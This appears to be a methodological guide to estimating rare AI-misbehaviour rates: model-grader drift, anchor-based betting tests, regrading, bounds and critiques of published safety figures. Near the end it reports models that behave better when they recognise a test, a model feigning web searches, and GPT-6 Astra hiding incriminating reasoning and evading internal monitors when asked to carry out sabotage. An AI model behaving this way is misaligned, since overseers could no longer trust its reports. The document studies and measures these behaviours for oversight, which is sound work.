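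The set of proposals that Mistral ranked in the top 30% also changed by 59%, only 14 percentage points more than the average change when the same version scored everything twice. Much of the change therefore came from noise or ties, so an auditor comparing two versions should also run each version twice.

Zhang and Yang propose checking a new version of a grader with about 200 scores on anchors before using it. They diagnose a resolution failure if more than half of the scores are identical, or if the grader barely separates sound cases from flawed ones. They diagnose a change of order if the old and new versions' rankings agree with each other less than either version agrees with itself. Otherwise, they diagnose a change of origin if the versions put more than 10% of cases on opposite sides of the pass mark. They set these thresholds after seeing some of the data. Applied to all the proposals,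 the second test would class even the Qwen update as a change of order, although Zhang and Yang treat it as mainly a change of origin.

The first threshold doesn't work for rare violations, because a grader that is working properly in the running example answers "not a violation" 99.7% of the time, so well over half of its verdicts are always identical. The auditor has to check instead whether the new version still flags known violations.

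Anchors also poorly predicted the size of a shift on other cases. They overstated Gemma's shift. When Zhang and Yang later compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the newer model was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and by 0.73 on a larger set. The two versions gave different pass-or-fail results for 12.5% of the anchors and 33% of the larger set. Calibrating on the anchors reduced disagreement on the larger set to 19%.

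In Sunkavalli's essay-scoring study, five version changes each moved the average score by 19 to 133 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Two made the grader more lenient and three made it stricter, so a newer model isn't reliably stricter or more lenient. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient between versions 4 and 4.5, then 133 points stricter in version 4.6. A school that switched from version 4.5 to 4.6 would see its students' average fall by that much even if they wrote as well as before.

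Calibrating each version on 100 essays with human scores removed this false decline on average, although a single calibration was typically off by about 7 points. A simple paired test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts when both versions scored the same 20 essays. Detecting the smallest shift took about 100 essays. These analyses were exploratory.

The old version of a grader may no longer be available to compare with the new one. The provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 from accounts like Sunkavalli's between the scoring of the Portuguese essays and the English ones. An auditor who relies on a hosted model should therefore store every verdict and run the old and new versions side by side while both are available.

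### Anchor sets and a test that allows constant checking

Some updates are unannounced, so the auditor may not know when to compare versions. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to watch for them continuously, using a fixed set of cases that people have already scored.

1. Before monitoring starts, choose the anchors, collect human scores for them and freeze both.
2. Have the model grader score every anchor, and record the average gap between its scores and the human ones.
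3. While the grader works through normal traffic, have it rescore a randomly drawn anchor at regular intervals, such as after every fifth case.
4. Start with an imaginary stake of 1 and bet that the gap has changed. After each anchor, multiply the stake by 1 + λ(q₀ − g), where q₀ is the original average gap and g is the latest gap, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The size of the bet, λ, may depend only on earlier results. A second bet with the sign reversed looks for a change in the other direction.
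5. Raise an alarm if a stake reaches a set limit.
6. Run a similar test on the scores from normal traffic. If only that test raises an alarm, blame the product. If the anchors raise one first, or within a set number of cases afterwards, blame the grader.

If the grader hasn't changed, the bets are fair because the multiplier averages 1. Someone who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Li runs ten bets at once, one in each direction for each of five scores, so a limit of 100 keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 10%. The auditor can look at the stakes after every anchor without raising that risk, a property statisticians call anytime validity.

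An ordinary significance test isn't reliable when repeated after every anchor, for the same reason that an auditor can't keep extending a sample until the assistant passes. In Li's simulations, repeating such a test this way on recent results raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting test.

The attribution rule works because changes in the product can't affect the anchors. Its one deliberate limitation is that when the grader and the product have both changed, it attributes the change to the grader alone. Li reasons that nobody should trust an alarm about the product until the grader has been recalibrated.

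To test the method on a real change, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through simulated streams of 1,200 assistant responses. With 200 anchors and a rescoring after every fifth response, the test detected the change in all 60 runs, typically about 500 responses later. (Another table gives a detection rate of 97%, perhaps because two of the alarms came before the change.) On a second data set, made up of summaries, the test detected the change in 50 of 60 runs. With 50 anchors and a rescoring after every twentieth item, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each data set.

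The test never attributed this change to the product, but this is weak evidence that it works. The new model was more lenient, and the test on normal traffic checked only for falling scores, so it was unlikely to raise an alarm. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder case. With a window of 300 cases, the rule correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on assistant responses and in all 120 runs on summaries.

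The rule can be badly wrong when there are too few anchors. With an artificially harsh grader, 50 anchors and rescoring after every twentieth response, it wrongly attributed the lower scores to the product in 48 of 60 runs. The normal traffic contained so much evidence of lower scores that it triggered its alarm long before the anchors triggered theirs.

### Why 200 random anchors are too few

Li's graders gave detailed scores, and the new model shifted the most affected score by about 7% of its range. In the running example, the verdicts are yes or no, and doubling the false positive rate changes only 0.2% of the verdicts on harmless conversations.

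A random set of 200 harmless anchor conversations would contain 0.4 false flags on average before the change and 0.8 after it. If the new version keeps its old false flags and adds as many new ones, there is a 67% chance that it gives all 200 anchors the same verdicts as before. In that case, if the grader is consistent, rescoring the same anchors would not reveal the change, however many times it was repeated.

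The next table shows how many known non-violations the auditor would need for an 80% chance of detecting the change with an ordinary test at the 5% level.

| Comparison | Non-violations needed |
|---|---|
| A new random sample each time | About 11,700 before and 11,700 after |
| The same conversations, if the new version shares none of its false flags with the old one | About 11,700 |
| The same conversations, if it keeps half of the old false flags | About 7,800 |
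| The same conversations, if it keeps all of them and adds new ones | About 4,000 |

A betting test isn't much quicker. If the auditor knows that the grader's old false-flag rate was 0.2% and bets that the new one is 0.4%, each false flag doubles the stake and each correct verdict multiplies it by 0.998. The test signals a change when the stake reaches 20 times its starting value, which allows a 5% risk of false alarm. To reach that limit, the grader would typically have to judge about 3,900 different harmless conversations after the change.

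Asking the grader for a score as well as a verdict could reveal an update much sooner, as it did with Sunkavalli's 20 essays. But scores on harmless conversations may shift without changing any verdicts, so a change in scores is only a reason to investigate.

### Anchors near the boundary

False flags usually come from conversations that resemble violations, so these conversations make far more informative anchors. Suppose 1% of harmless conversations are near misses, such as honest warnings about real deadlines, and all false flags are among them. The grader then flags 20% of near misses in June and 40% in July. The auditor needs only about 80 near misses each time to have the same 80% chance of detecting the change.

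About 80 known violations would also be enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60%. An anchor set with 100 violations and 100 near misses can therefore detect both changes, but the auditor has to test the two groups separately. If sensitivity fell by 20 points while false flags on near misses rose by 20, the average gap over all 200 anchors would stay the same, and Li's test would miss the change because it uses only that average.

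The auditor also has to choose the near misses carefully. If they are the harmless conversations that the grader flagged in June, some of those flags were slips that the grader won't repeat on a second reading, so it will seem to have become more lenient. The auditor would do better to choose anchors by some other sign, such as a different model's risk score, or to have the grader judge them again after selection and use those verdicts as the baseline.

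Boundary anchors show that something has changed, but not how much the monthly rate has moved. The auditor needs to know how common near misses are in real traffic to work that out. Boundary anchors also can't reveal a new kind of mistake. For example, if the update makes the grader flag coding conversations that mention a project deadline, none of the sales anchors will show it. Adding some random conversations from each part of the service helps a little.

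The test would work without the human scores, which are the same before and after and so cancel out when the auditor compares the average gaps. They matter once the test has raised an alarm, because they help to show whether the new verdicts are better or worse than the old. If the developer revises the norm, the panel has to judge the anchors again. Li likewise recommends refreshing the human scores when the standard behind them changes.

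Anchors work less well for human graders, who may recognise a conversation from last month and repeat their old verdict. The auditor can instead mix a fresh batch of June's conversations into July's and hide the dates, so that graders see each old conversation only once more. The auditor then compares the new verdicts on the June batch with the stored ones.

### Regrading old cases to join a series

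When the auditor knows that a model grader has changed, they can have the new version judge all of June's conversations again, which is simpler than using anchors. If the old version flagged 2,798 and the new one flags 4,796, the auditor knows exactly how the apparent rate for June has changed. This comparison needs no human labels and has no sampling error, though repeat runs of the same version may differ slightly. It works even if the provider has withdrawn the old version, as long as the auditor kept the conversations and the old version's verdicts.

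The panel then needs to read only the conversations on which the two versions disagree. If it reads 100 of the roughly 2,000 new flags and confirms none, at most about 60 of the 2,000 are likely to be violations. If it confirms many, the new version is catching violations that the old one missed, and the earlier figures were too low.

With both versions' results for June, the auditor can make the monthly figures comparable. The cleanest way is to regrade every past month with the new version. If the auditor has kept only the totals for earlier months, they have to convert figures from one version to the other, and the right conversion depends on what changed. Suppose the true violation rate doubles to 0.2% in August. The new version flags 0.56% of conversations, and the old one would have flagged 0.36%. Subtracting June's difference of 0.20 points gives the correct 0.36%, but dividing by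 June's ratio of 1.71 gives 0.33%, which understates the increase. Subtraction works here because the update added false flags. If the update had changed only the share of violations that the grader catches, and false flags were negligible, dividing by the ratio would be correct.

An auditor who uses the two-stage design every month has much less need to convert results, because updating the grading model changes the estimate's precision but doesn't bias it. The panel itself can still drift, so the auditor needs to keep mixing old conversations in with the new ones.

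The work needed to join a series after a revision of the norm depends on whether the new norm is narrower or broader. If it is strictly narrower, it can only remove violations, so the panel has to reread only the 90 that it confirmed in June's two-stage sample. If it is broader, any of the other 3,510 conversations might now be a violation, including all 3,000 that the model didn't flag. The panel also has to reread the conversations using the new exemplars and without seeing its old verdicts, or it may repeat them.

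## Reporting a bound and checking someone else's

By the end of July, the panel has read its 3,600 conversations from June, and the auditor has to report the result to people who took no part in the audit. The two-stage calculation gave a violation rate of 0.07% to 0.23%, or 0.07% to 0.26% with the wider allowance that guarantees 95% coverage. A defensible sentence would be:

"Of the 1,000,000 conversations that users of the consumer app began in June, a majority of our five graders, using version 1 of the exemplars, would label between 0.07% and 0.26% as pressure (95% confidence interval)."

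Anyone who wants to check that sentence needs the details behind it. The auditor could publish them in a table like this one, which adds invented results for the anchors and for other definitions.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | All conversations begun in the consumer app from 1 to 30 June, in any language, except those of staff and automated tests |
| Norm | The assistant does not pressure a user into a decision; 60 exemplars, version 1, dated 31 May |
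| Panel | Five graders who had no part in building the assistant and who voted separately; three votes make a violation |
| Sampling design | A model grader split the month into 5,895 flagged and 994,105 unflagged conversations; the panel read random samples of 600 and 3,000 |
| Findings | 90 violations among the flagged conversations, none among the unflagged, no "cannot tell" |
| Sampling error | Estimate 0.09%, 95% interval 0.07% to 0.26% |
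| Grader error | No correction, because the panel's majority defines a violation; the model's errors affect only the precision |
| Other definitions | All five graders: 0.04% (0.02% to 0.20%). At least one grader: 1.1% (0.7% to 1.6%) |
| Dates of grading | 1 to 28 July |
| Anchors | In the last week, the panel reread 30 violations and 30 near misses from the first week; one verdict changed in each group |

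The raw counts let a reader recalculate the interval and see how uncertain the anchor result is. The panel changed its verdict on only one of 30 anchor violations, but it could still be reversing up to 15% of such verdicts, at 95% confidence.

### Three sentences that claim too much

The sentence "Our grader read a million conversations and found pressure in 0.59% of them" gives the apparent rate. The panel rejected 510 of the 600 flags it checked, so most of the 0.59% is false flags. The estimate is based on the 3,600 conversations, although reading a million sounds more thorough.

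The claim "In June, 99.9% of conversations were free of pressure" comes from subtracting the estimate of 0.09% from 100%. It omits the interval, which allows for as many as 2,600 violations. "Free of pressure" also suggests that nobody would object to the other conversations, but at least one grader would object to about 1.1% of all that month's conversations.

The sentence "There is a 95% chance that the assistant pressures fewer than 0.26% of its users" misstates a bound on June's conversations in three ways. The 95% describes how often the method works, not the odds for this month. The present tense extends the June result to every other month. The sentence also counts users instead of conversations. If 100,000 users had ten conversations each and nobody experienced pressure twice, 1,000 violations would affect 0.1% of conversations but 1% of users.

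### Why the definition needs its own line

An auditor can combine sampling error and grader error in one limit by splitting the 5% error allowance evenly between them. Suppose a grader reads 3,000 random conversations and flags none, and in a separate test she caught 80 of 100 known violations. The 97.5% upper bound on her flag rate is 0.123%, and the 97.5% lower bound on her sensitivity is 71%. Dividing the first by the second gives an upper bound of about 0.17% on the violation rate. This bound holds at least 95% of the time, provided the test violations are as hard to spot as real ones.

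Showing the two parts separately still helps, because readers can then see what would improve the result. Testing the grader on ten times as many known violations, with the same success rate, would lower the bound only to 0.16%. Reading twice as many conversations with no flags would halve the bound.

If the auditor has only an opinion about the grader's sensitivity, the bound has to include a condition, such as "if the grader catches at least 60% of violations". The stated confidence doesn't account for the chance that this condition is false.

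An error allowance can't cover the choice of definition, because collecting more data can't settle which definition is right. In the table above, each definition has its own estimate and interval. Merging them into a range of 0.02% to 1.6% would not give an estimate of the rate under any one definition.

### Deciding before looking

Before the panel reads any conversations, the auditor should write down the definition, population, sample sizes, error allowance, stopping rule and formula for the interval. The plan also has to cover "cannot tell" verdicts. The report should give the date of and reason for any later change.

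Williams and colleagues did something similar for their forecasts of GPT-5.4's behaviour. They fixed the grader prompts and registered three hypotheses in advance. One was that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates, which the results did not support (p = 0.66). Another was that their forecasts would be more accurate than those based on OpenAI's deliberately difficult test prompts, which the results narrowly supported (p = 0.047). If they had chosen their comparison afterwards, they could have published only the successful one.

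Their registration was also limited because the forecasts included a change the researchers made to the method after GPT-5.4's release. They did fix the forecasts before inspecting the real rates they would use as a check. This protects against picking favourable results, but it is weaker than publishing a forecast before release.

### Repeated reports and many norms

A developer that publishes a 95% upper bound every month should expect some of the bounds to be too low. Over a year of independent samples, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 46%. An auditor who wants 95% confidence that all twelve bounds are high enough can divide the 5% error allowance equally among the months. The bound from 3,000 conversations without a violation then rises from 0.10% to 0.18%.

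The same approach works if the developer wants an interim result. Suppose the auditor reports after 1,500 conversations and again after 3,000, with an allowance of 2.5% each time. If the panel finds nothing, the first bound is 0.25% and the second is 0.12%. Without the interim report, the final bound would be 0.10%.

Testing many norms at once causes the same problem. Suppose the panel judges the same 3,000 conversations for 20 norms, and the assistant breaks each norm in 0.1% of conversations. Each norm has about a 5% chance of showing no violations in the sample. If violations of different norms are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one norm will show none. That result would be due to chance, so a developer who reported it alone would mislead readers.

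Dividing the 5% error allowance among 20 norms leaves 0.25% for each. The rule of three then becomes a rule of six, because −ln 0.0025 is about 6. The bound from a sample of 3,000 with no violations doubles to 0.2%. This method works even if violations of different norms tend to occur together. The auditor should name all 20 norms in the report, including any with embarrassing results.

### When only an upper limit is reportable

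When a sample contains too few violations for a precise estimate, an auditor can follow Meta and publish only an upper limit. Meta warns that this limit may move by a few hundredths of a percentage point between reports without any real change. In a sample of 3,000 conversations, finding one violation instead of none raises the limit from 0.10% to 0.16%. The limit also depends on the sample size, so a developer could halve its published limit by doubling a sample with no violations, without improving the assistant. A useful report therefore gives the sample size and the number of violations beside the limit.

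Choosing between an upper bound and a two-sided interval after seeing the count can make a report wrong more often than its stated confidence level allows. Suppose an auditor gives a 95% upper bound when there are few violations and a two-sided 95% interval when there are more. For some true rates, the upper bound is too low up to 5% of the time and the interval's lower end is too high up to 2.5% of the time, so the report is wrong up to 7.5% of the time. Using the two-sided interval's upper end in both cases avoids this. For a sample of 3,000 with no violations, it raises the bound from 0.100% to 0.123%.

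Upper limits are harder to justify when nobody has named the violation in advance. Williams and colleagues' third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and their automated audit found none. By the rule of three, about 100,000 clean conversations would support that limit if the audit caught every case. The evidence that the audit can detect new misbehaviour, which the researchers call limited, comes from one fairly common case, in which an earlier model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. If the audit caught only half of new cases, the limit would double.

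### What the June result leaves open

The interval for June doesn't bound July's rate, even if the developer doesn't change the model. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found that the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this variation.

The bound also doesn't cover uses that the auditor left out. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The model may break the norm against pressure less often in the consumer app than in other products, and a sales agent built on the same model could have a much higher rate.

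A model's rate is also not the same as a service's rate. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI extrapolates how often the model breaks OpenAI's content policies. OpenAI expects lower rates in actual use because the estimate leaves out other safeguards.

A system might also behave differently when someone is checking it. The June audit has some protection against this because the auditor drew the sample after the conversations had ended, so the assistant couldn't have treated the sampled conversations differently. Staged tests lack this protection. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from ordinary use, it classified as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests, 5.4% of real conversations, and 5.1% of their simulated conversations, which began with real ones.

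There is some evidence that a model can behave better when it recognises a test, though the ability to recognise one doesn't prove that it does. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested modestly increased some misbehaviour.

Finally, the interval applies only to the votes of these five people. If all five worked for the developer, the calculation would still be valid, but outsiders would have less reason to accept their judgment of what counts as pressure.

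### How to read a published rate

A published figure may not be a violation rate. Facebook explains that people see harmful posts when its systems catch them late, when it wrongly leaves them up, or when nobody detects them. A sample of views includes all three cases, while a count of removed posts includes only what the company caught.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) provides a checklist for results judged by models, which readers can use when the reported figure is a rate. Authors should state what they are estimating, whether and how they corrected the estimate, which sources of randomness the interval covers, and how accurate the judge is. When the judge looks unreliable, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method that gives the most favourable result.

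The checklist item on judge quality needs care when violations are rare. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality by Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false positive rate. For the running example's two model graders, J is 0.798 and 0.895. The second grader has the higher J, but 85% of its flags are false, compared with 71% for the first. Comparing the false positive rate directly with the published rate is more informative in this case.

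Three published results show what such a check can find: the estimates in OpenAI's October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, the study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues, and the comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The table covers the system card's comparison as the card's overview presents it.

| | Signs of psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | Severe reality distortion potential (Sharma and colleagues) | Serious misaligned behaviour (OpenAI) |
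|---|---|---|---|
| Result | About 0.07% of weekly users, 0.01% of messages | 0.076% of conversations | Roughly half as many flags for Astra as for Sol |
| Who judged | A detection system based on OpenAI's own taxonomy | Claude Opus 4.5, after screening by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grader not named |
| What they sampled | ChatGPT use; sample size not given | 1,499,397 random consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 | Simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent |
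| Treatment of errors | A note that useful detection means tolerating some false flags; no error rates | Comparison with one person's ratings; no correction | No error rates |
| Interval | None | 95%, sampling error only | None |

### OpenAI's sensitive conversations

OpenAI's percentages describe users, not mistakes by ChatGPT. A user who shows signs of mania can still get an excellent reply. OpenAI says an update reduced the rate of replies that fall short of its standards in mental health conversations by 65%, but it doesn't give the rate itself. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

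The clinicians' agreement of 71% to 77% doesn't show how accurate the 0.07% figure is. They rated whether the model's responses were desirable, not whether users showed signs of illness. Even two clinicians who each called a random 20% of responses undesirable would agree 68% of the time.

Without error rates, readers can't tell how much of the 0.07% is false flags. If OpenAI made no correction and its system wrongly flagged 0.03% of users, over 40% of the total would be mistakes. OpenAI also warns that the estimates may change materially. Adding up its figures for different problems would count some people twice, because one user can show signs of both suicidal thinking and emotional reliance.

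OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports test results from the same month. The August version of the model gave disallowed responses in about 73% of the mental health tests, and the October version in about 7%. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its models handled badly, and says that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

The evidence supports the claim that in autumn 2025, OpenAI's system estimated, with an unknown margin of error, that around 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania as OpenAI defines them.

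### Anthropic's disempowerment rates

Sharma and colleagues give much more detail, so a reader can test their result. The rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, and sampling error alone gives an interval of roughly 0.072% to 0.081%. The interval is narrow because the sample is large, but the check on the classifier was far smaller. One person rated 50 conversations on seven measures, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating as that person 74% of the time.

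Fifty conversations are too few to show that the false positive rate is low enough to support a result of this size. The screening step passed 110,233 conversations to Opus. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of those as severe, its mistakes could account for almost the whole result, yet a classifier with that error rate has a 61% chance of making no mistakes on 50 harmless conversations. The severe ratings are probably not all wrong, because the study describes recurring patterns, such as the assistant confirming that users were under surveillance. These patterns, however, appear in summaries that Claude also wrote.

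The estimate of what the screening missed is also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues measured it on 5,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. The screener discarded 78% of these conversations but 93% of the main sample, so the two sets evidently differed. In the main sample, it may have missed more or less than the 12% of moderate and severe cases it missed in the test.

They think their figures for distortion that actually happened, such as the 0.048% of conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief, are probably lower bounds, because many people never return to tell the assistant about the harm. This is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false flags push the figure up. They refined that classifier on only a handful of real examples, and they consider this reasonable assurance that false flags are rare. But a handful of true positives can't show that a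 classifier wrongly flags far fewer than one conversation in 2,000, so the true rate could be below 0.048%.

The definition also matters for anyone quoting the rate. A "severe" rating covers fabricated information as well as confirmed delusions. The classifier rates the potential for distortion, so a user who ignored the assistant's false claims could still count toward the 0.076%.

In the study, Claude Opus 4.5, following Anthropic's prompts, rated about 0.076% of consumer conversations in one week of December 2025 as having severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. The study doesn't show how many of those ratings a panel of people would confirm.

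### GPT-6 Astra's halved flags

The result for GPT-6 Astra compares two models, so a reader needs the counts for both. If the flags fell from 20 to 10, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time between two equally safe models, assuming independent flags and equal numbers of tasks. A fall from 200 to 100 would be convincing evidence of a real difference. The card's overview gives only the ratio, although the card reports 95% intervals for one set of tests, on resistance to known tricks for obtaining harmful answers.

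Flags could also halve because the grader misses more. If its sensitivity were 80% for Sol and 40% for Astra, it would raise half as many correct flags for the same behaviour. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage. A grader that relied on the reasoning might therefore catch less of Astra's misbehaviour. False flags could instead make the fall in misbehaviour look smaller than it was. If 40 of Sol's 100 flags and 40 of Astra's 50 were false, real misbehaviour would have fallen from 60 cases to 10.

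Fiedler's experiments show that a comparison can mislead badly when a judge is less accurate on one model than on the other. He used two judges to compare two models' answers to biology questions. One model was truly better by 4.8 percentage points, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened the apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. That judge was close to useless on the better model's answers (J = 0.09) and mediocre on the other's (J = 0.38).

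When violations are rare, a much smaller difference can distort the corrected rate. In the earlier example of an updated grader, the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.4%. This changed J by only 0.002 but made the corrected rate three and a half times too high. An auditor who compares two versions of an assistant should therefore have the panel check flagged and unflagged cases from both.

On 9 September, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings. The overview supports the claim that, in the simulation, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol on one large set of internal coding tasks. Whether Astra misbehaved half as often depends on the flagging error rates for each model.
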